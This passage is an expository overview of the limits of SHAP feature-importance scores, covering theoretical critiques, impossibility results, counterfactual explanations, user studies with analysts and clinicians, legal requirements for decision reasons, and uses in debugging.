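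An irrelevant feature can even have the largest Shapley value. One of their examples can be read as a lender's rule to phone anyone who applies online with exactly one of three documents missing. Suppose half of applicants apply online and half supply each document, with all four independent. An applicant who applies online with all three documents gets no call, and the documents alone guarantee that. Applying online is therefore irrelevant to this outcome, but it has a Shapley value of +0.17, while each document has −0.12.

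In another example, a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a lender checks savings for people who apply in a branch and income for people who apply online, and half of all applicants would pass each check. For an online applicant who would pass both, income and applying online together form a minimal sufficient set. But applying online raises the average output when only her income is known and lowers it by the same amount when only her savings are known, so the two effects cancel.

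The proofs don't show how common the mismatches are in practice. For models with five yes-or-no features, the lower bound guarantees only that at least 14 of about 4.3 billion possible models give a relevant feature a value of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their bounds as loose, so the true number may be much larger, and their earlier search found that mismatches were not unusual in small models. But neither the bounds nor the search is evidence about the models that lenders and hospitals train.

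Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, extended the critique to models that predict quantities. One of their models has two yes-or-no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, x₁ alone guarantees an output of 1. But its SHAP value is zero, because it raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 when it becomes known first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when it becomes known second. x₂, which is irrelevant here, has a SHAP value of 0.25. The same problem occurs in models whose outputs change smoothly, so sudden jumps in the output do not cause it.

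### A value function based on guarantees

The critics keep Shapley's formula and propose a different value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, define it as

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

With this function, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on how an analyst numbers the classes. In the example with savings and a guarantor, savings score 1 and the missing guarantor scores 0.

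But the new scores leave out the information about averages that SHAP values contain. Only the full set of features guarantees Dana's refusal, so each one gets 1/3. These scores correctly show that she could reverse the decision by changing any one of the three, but they don't show that her short time at the address is the unusual part of her application. The value function also gives zero to a set of features that almost guarantees the decision. Her income and time at the address, for example, have a value of zero as a set, even though they would lead to refusal unless she owed £500 or less.

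Létoffé and colleagues built a program, nuSHAP, to estimate the new scores. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a 0-to-1 measure of overlap among the top five features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 on one artificial dataset, but below 0.2 on several others and almost zero on images of handwritten digits. They describe these results as essentially no correlation, which fits the low results but not the high ones. The experiment also can't show which ranking is more useful, because the two methods measure different things.

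For complex models, nuSHAP uses only a sample of cases to check whether feature values guarantee a decision. If the sample is the training data and an applicant's exact income occurs only once, her income appears to guarantee the decision by itself, because no other case in the sample could contradict it.

### Is the question about averages or guarantees?

A defender of SHAP can reply that its values in these examples correctly answer a different question. If we know only that an applicant lacks a guarantor, the chance of approval is 50%, compared with 75% for all applicants, so a negative contribution is reasonable. Whether this particular applicant's other features guarantee approval anyway is a separate question.

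Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They answer that a score of zero for a feature of "paramount importance" will mislead human decision-makers, whatever else the score may mean. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. This statement is ambiguous, because the guarantor has no influence on this applicant's approval but does influence the model's output for people without savings. Shapley's null player axiom guarantees zero only for features that make no difference to any coalition, so it doesn't cover a feature that is irrelevant to a single decision.

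Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that cites its contributions to discoveries in science, engineering and business, and they reply that popularity does not establish rigour. NeurIPS, the conference where Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, did not accept *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and the paper recommends reading the reviews, which are public. *Communications of the ACM* later accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

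The critique correctly holds that a SHAP value of zero does not prove that a feature did not matter, and that a large value does not prove that it was needed. It does not show that SHAP's averages are wrong or useless. An analyst looking for unusual features in an application may reasonably prefer averages, but a lender that tells an applicant "we refused you because of x" is claiming that x was relevant, and SHAP values do not support that claim.

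### When a positive score points the wrong way

People also use SHAP values to guess what would happen if a feature changed. Even in a model with a single feature, this can fail. Suppose a credit score depends only on x, the share of her credit limit that an applicant uses:

f(x) = 4x(1 − x)

If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average output is 2/3. Because x is the only feature, its SHAP value is the whole difference between the output and that average, f(x) − 2/3.

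| x | Output | SHAP value | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.84 | +0.17 | Output rises |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.33 | Almost none |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | +0.17 | Output falls |
| 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.00 | Output falls quickly |

The applicants at 0.3 and 0.7 have identical SHAP values but need opposite advice. The SHAP value is largest where a small change in x has almost no effect, and it is near zero at a point where the output is changing quickly. SHAP compares the output with the average over all applicants, so it doesn't measure the slope of the curve at any point.

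### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result that applies to every complete and linear method, including SHAP. Completeness, another name for the efficiency axiom, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

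The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the background cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the reader is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any specified way inside that neighbourhood and follow connected straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and uses only the feature's scores to decide. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising a falling model, and specificity is the probability of correctly recognising a rising one, each measured for the model on which the reader does worst. The theorem states that

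specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no way of reading the scores can do better. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as the output changing or staying the same.

The curve illustrates the idea of the proof. For a model that uses only one feature, a complete and linear method must give that feature the output minus the average. We can therefore change the model's behaviour near the applicant without changing the score, as long as we adjust the outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same. We replace the curve between 0.6 and 0.8 with a line that rises through 0.84 at x = 0.7, and choose outputs that average 0.623 for the rest of the range. The overall average is still 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.623 = 0.667, so the SHAP value at 0.7 is still +0.17, but the output near 0.7 now rises with x. A reader who sees only the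 SHAP value must give the same answer for both models, and it will be wrong for one of them.

The theorem does not apply to models known to be linear. In such a model, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the feature's weight, as it did for Dana. The theorem's second assumption also does not fit decision trees, whose outputs change in steps, although Günther and colleagues proved a related result for trees of unlimited depth.

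### How much does the worst case matter?

The theorem concerns the model on which a reader does worst, and trained models aren't designed to mislead her, so it doesn't show that SHAP gives the wrong direction half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ordinary statistical tests meet the same standard, since a test with a 5% error rate must stay within that rate for every process the hypothesis allows. The comparison is fair when someone wants a guarantee, for example in medicine. An engineer who only wants hints about where to look for errors can accept a method that usually works.

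The paper also covers an average case, using curves of the form axⁿ − x with a random value of a. Under its conditions, between 25% and 50% of the time, the sign of the SHAP value at x = 1 did not match the direction of the curve. The problem therefore isn't limited to a few contrived models, though real networks may behave differently from these curves.

They therefore tested neural networks trained on eight datasets, five of them tables and three of them collections of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 randomly chosen test cases per network. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs, which gave them the correct answers to two questions:

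- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Does the output vary unusually strongly when the feature changes?

SHAP was close to random guessing on both questions in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as LIME or the model's slope at that point, did much better on some of the tables. On the images, every method was close to random guessing.

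The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage because it used the SHAP values directly. Even in a linear model, a SHAP value gives the wrong direction when its sign differs from that of the feature's weight, as it did for Dana's debt. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average might have helped on tables where the networks were nearly linear. But many people do read the sign of a SHAP value as a direction, and the experiments are good evidence against doing so.

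### Scores near a complicated boundary

Local explanations can also differ sharply between similar people. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and receive the same diagnosis. The decision boundary near them winds back and forth, so cholesterol can be the top feature for one patient and sodium for the other. Their example uses the model's slope as the importance score, but their method also works with SHAP.

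The method estimates how much can be learned about one person's explanation from a neighbour's. It samples points on the decision boundary near both people and measures the distance between these points along the boundary. This equals the direct distance if the boundary is straight, but it is longer if the boundary winds, and the method then treats the explanations as less similar. Hill and colleagues proved that adding a bend to a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers this similarity. When little can be learned about a person's explanation from her neighbours', the method reports high uncertainty. The reported uncertainty can also include random variation from estimating the scores.

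An explanation with high uncertainty can still be correct, because the model may really treat the two patients differently. The warning is useful to a doctor who might otherwise apply one patient's explanation to the other, but it doesn't show how far either patient is from a different diagnosis.

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe how, near boundaries, the best way to change a decision can switch suddenly from raising a feature to lowering it. Methods whose scores change continuously, including SHAP, can fail at such points, a problem that Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven studied.

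### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would change the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define it as a set of inputs that would change the decision if they all changed, but not if only some of them did. For Dana, paying off £3,500 of debt is one such explanation, and earning £7,000 more a year is another.

SHAP values can't replace this information, even if an analyst computes them for the decision instead of the score. Suppose two lenders each consider whether an applicant has savings and whether she has a guarantor, which are independent. The first lender approves only applicants who have both, and 80% of its applicants have savings and 80% have a guarantor. The second approves applicants who have either, and the corresponding figures are both 40%. Both lenders approve 64% of applicants. An applicant with neither gets the same SHAP values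 from both lenders, −0.32 for each factor, but she would need both to be approved by the first lender and only one to be approved by the second.

Counterfactual explanations have uses besides giving advice. BigInsight (2021), a Norwegian research centre, lists three purposes that Wachter and colleagues described in 2017: helping people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what they would need to change. If a bank blocks a card payment because its program wrongly recorded the payment as foreign, a counterfactual explanation that mentions the location shows the customer which fact to dispute.

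There are usually many counterfactuals to choose from. A course at the Politecnico di Torino (2024) teaches that a good one should stay close to the original case, change few features and have realistic values, so it should not require anyone to become younger, for example. The course also recommends offering several different options. But closeness depends on how the program compares different units. Ranking Dana's options would require a rule for whether two years and four months at an address is a bigger change than £3,500 of debt. When a model approves several separate groups, the nearest counterfactual shows a way into only one of them.

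A counterfactual describes only the current model and threshold. Dana could wait two years and four months at her address, and the lender could retrain its model or raise its threshold in the meantime. The calculation also changes one feature while keeping the others fixed, which may be impossible in practice. A better-paid job might require her to move, which would reset her time at the address.

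Following the advice may get a person approved without making them more likely to repay. Freiesleben and his co-authors argue that advice on changing a decision should help people improve their real qualifications instead of gaming the model. If the lender's model uses time at an address as a stand-in for unrecorded job loss, staying at the same address would raise Dana's credit score without making her income more secure. Freiesleben also argues that adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, are counterfactuals that change the prediction but not the fact the model is supposed to predict.

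### Asking the model directly

The most direct way to check a proposed change is to run the model on it. If a lender reruns its model with Dana's debt reduced to £500, it gets a credit score of 60 and knows that this change would be enough. The lender doesn't need background data or a way to divide the score among the features.

Checking every possible small change takes more work. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs a program needs to detect whether a model responds to a feature. They assume that the output can't change faster than some maximum rate L. If n inputs are drawn at random within a distance δ of the case, the probability of detecting a response of at least ε is at least

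1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

The test never reports a response that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a response to one feature. For ten features that might change together, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. The required runs grow exponentially with the number of features, so the test works best for a short list of changes that someone might realistically make.

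The calculation also doesn't cover random forests, because their outputs jump at each split and have no maximum rate of change. Random queries can miss a narrow range of incomes that the forest treats differently. A lender with access to the trees can avoid this by reading off the income thresholds and testing one income in each range they define. For an applicant whose other features stay fixed, this covers every output that a change in income could produce.

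## How people read and use importance scores

People can misread a correct importance score, or understand it and still not make better decisions. Dana's −15 for her short time at her address is correct because it follows from the lender's rule. A loan officer who takes it to mean a 15% higher risk of default has misread it. Another officer may read it correctly and still make the same decision she would have made from the credit score alone. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), researchers mostly evaluate explanations by computation and less often through user studies.

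### Do readers understand the charts?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model of people's incomes and a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so people can read it directly. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Four of the 11 noticed something odd about age. One GAM user said the chart "clearly shows" the effect of being 38 and concluded that it made sense. Only one participant noticed that three categories of government employee were really the same. On average, the participants spotted 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

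The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use. Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the score axis meant on a chart for a single prediction, and 55% did not understand it at all. These percentages combine SHAP and GAM users. SHAP users answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly than GAM users. More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model.

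Results from a recent clinical study look much more encouraging. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed real patients' results to 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians, who interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). The two studies may have tested different levels of understanding. A nurse can see that a high temperature raised a patient's score without knowing that SHAP measures the rise from an average, the kind of detail Kaur and colleagues asked about.

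All 30 clinicians preferred the version with SHAP values, but liking an explanation is not evidence that it is correct or useful. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, staff who treat heart disease also liked SHAP. One said the top feature "matches what I would have guessed", and another did not know what a SHAP value was. An explanation that matches a doctor's expectations is reassuring but gives her little reason to change her mind. A faulty model can also produce explanations that match her expectations. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules. Nurses who used them more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but satisfied nurses may be more willing to look at them. The researchers did not test whether the nurses understood the explanations.

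### Decisions with and without SHAP

To find out whether SHAP improves decisions, researchers need to compare the decisions of people who see both a model's output and its SHAP values with those of people who see only the output. Three studies made this comparison among people reviewing cases that a model had flagged.

| Study | Reviewers | Accuracy with output only | Accuracy with output and SHAP |
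|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues | 102 students | 59% | 61% |
| Jesus and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | 51.0% | 59.7% |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | 82.2% | 81.9% |

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), students judged whether a random forest had correctly predicted that a person earned more than $50,000. They judged ten cases, each first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and a further test showed that the difference was smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone. But the model had only five features, so the students could easily consider all of them without help.

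In a second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school grades from 13 features. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference in accuracy, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. SHAP did change what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 11 of 29 people with them.

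*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. Half of the purchases in the experiment were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The analysts were most accurate, at 62%, when they saw only the details of the purchase. Adding the model's score made them faster but reduced their accuracy to 51%. Adding SHAP values to the score raised it to 59.7%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

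*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, and the analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Accuracy is a poor measure in this setting because approving every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were. The researchers instead measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

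| What the analysts saw besides the purchase details | Revenue lost | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Model's score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and SHAP values | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |

None of the explanations significantly changed lost revenue compared with the score alone. SHAP made the analysts significantly slower, and explanations built from randomly chosen features worked about as well as SHAP. The analysts rated the information in the random explanations much lower, so they could tell something was wrong, but their decisions were no worse. SHAP was the first explanation they saw, so some of the extra time may have come from getting used to it. The study had only three analysts, so its results may not apply to other teams.

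*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study in which 37 participants, including professional analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The study compared reviews done without an explanation to reviews done with one of eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. No version significantly improved accuracy. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

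Some versions made people more confident. Conditional SHAP multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. Marginal SHAP multiplied them by 1.11, which could easily be due to chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, which is a reason to worry about this bias but does not prove that people accepted more of the model's mistakes.

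They also found that common computational tests did not predict which explanations people would find clear. For example, participants were less confident when they saw explanations concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume that readers prefer them. A developer therefore can't rely on a computational benchmark alone to choose the best explanation for users.

Clinical studies often can't isolate the effect of SHAP. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether lung cancer patients' disease would be under control, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP values. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. The physicians recognised more of the patients whose disease would be under control (87% instead of 72%), but were slightly worse at recognising the others. The improvement might have come entirely from the model's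 predictions. Amarasinghe and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP values.

### When methods disagree

Analysts who try several methods often get different answers. In the first fraud experiment, Jesus and colleagues showed the six most important features for each purchase. For the same predictions of the same forest, SHAP's list shared only 53% of its features with the list from TreeInterpreter, which follows a case down each tree and records how the average output changes at every split. Across all its explanations, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, while SHAP used 89.

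Explanation methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues call the disagreement problem. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), they report that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. Practitioners often chose between explanations by rules of thumb, such as relying on a favourite method.

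An analyst would do better to choose the method that answers her question, as she would when choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP. If two methods are supposed to answer the same question, she can test them on a model whose workings she knows, or change a model's inputs and see how its output changes.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This may make explanations less confusing, but methods that agree can still be wrong. For example, marginal SHAP and permutation importance both feed a model impossible combinations of correlated features, so both can mislead in the same way.

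### What the law requires of a reason

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

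A ranked list of SHAP values does not provide this. For Dana, a counterfactual explanation such as "we would have approved you with a debt of £500" comes much closer. If a lender objects that such details reveal trade secrets, the court said the lender must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. SHAP values could help with part of this, but they don't show where the threshold was or whether an employee could overrule the model. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so Article 86 will probably have little practical effect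 before then.

US law is easier to satisfy with a ranked list. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say the applicant's credit score was too low. The official commentary says the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" would be an acceptable reason.

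The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. For a model that adds up separate effects, these differences from the average are marginal SHAP values with two different reference groups. Suppose that everyone who applies to Dana's lender earns less than £40,000, and that the averages are the same as before. On average, those who only just pass earn £29,000, owe £1,000 and have spent one year at their address.

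| Factor | Dana compared with all applicants | Dana compared with those who only just pass |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | −1 |
| Years at address | −15 | 0 |
| Debt | +2 | −6 |

The main reason is Dana's address in one comparison and her debt in the other. The lender may use either under the commentary, but the second is more useful to Dana because it points to a change that would get her approved. Conditional SHAP is riskier because it can name a feature that the lender's model never scored.

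Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom of choice is a serious problem when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. A lender that wants to defend a refusal can choose the method, the reference group and how to bin age or race, and there is usually no single correct explanation for comparison. The applicant cannot check the lender's explanation without access to the model. An auditor with that access could test the model directly, so the explanation would add little.

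A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the method and the reference group in advance and requiring lenders to keep the model so that an auditor can recompute the scores. But a lender could still choose between equally accurate models that rely on different features, so these rules would not fully answer Bordt and colleagues' objection.

### Debugging and exploration

The case for importance scores is stronger when the reader also wants to find the model's faults. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use a method until researchers have settled exactly what it measures. He says a method can mislead in some cases and still do more good than harm overall.

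Molnar also reports that permutation importance, partial dependence plots and SHAP usually gave him a coherent picture of a model, and that SHAP values reproduce the slopes of linear models and the curves of additive ones. He acknowledges that his experience is anecdotal, and that measuring the overall benefit would require a representative sample of how people use these methods. Linear and additive models are also the easiest cases, because people can read them without SHAP. But his argument works well for debugging, where a false alarm takes some of a developer's time and a correct one can prevent a serious error.

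Importance scores are particularly useful for finding leakage, which happens when the training data contain information that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. Suppose a lender's records include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower. The lender sends these letters only after a missed payment, so the column predicts default very well in old records but is always zero for new applicants. It would probably have the longest bar on a SHAP chart, which should prompt a developer to ask when the lender recorded it. A high score alone does not show that the column is a leak, so she still needs to know how the lender collected the data. She should also check columns with shorter bars, because the importance can be split among several columns that record the same leak.

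Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that, like SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs, to find out which pixels led an image classifier to recognise horses. In some photos, the highest scores were on a small line of text in the corner rather than on the horse. Many of the horse photos in the training data came from one source and carried its tag, so the classifier had learned to rely on the tag. The test photos had it too, which made the classifier look accurate. To confirm the fault, the researchers removed the tag from horse photos, and the classifier no longer recognised the horses. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse.
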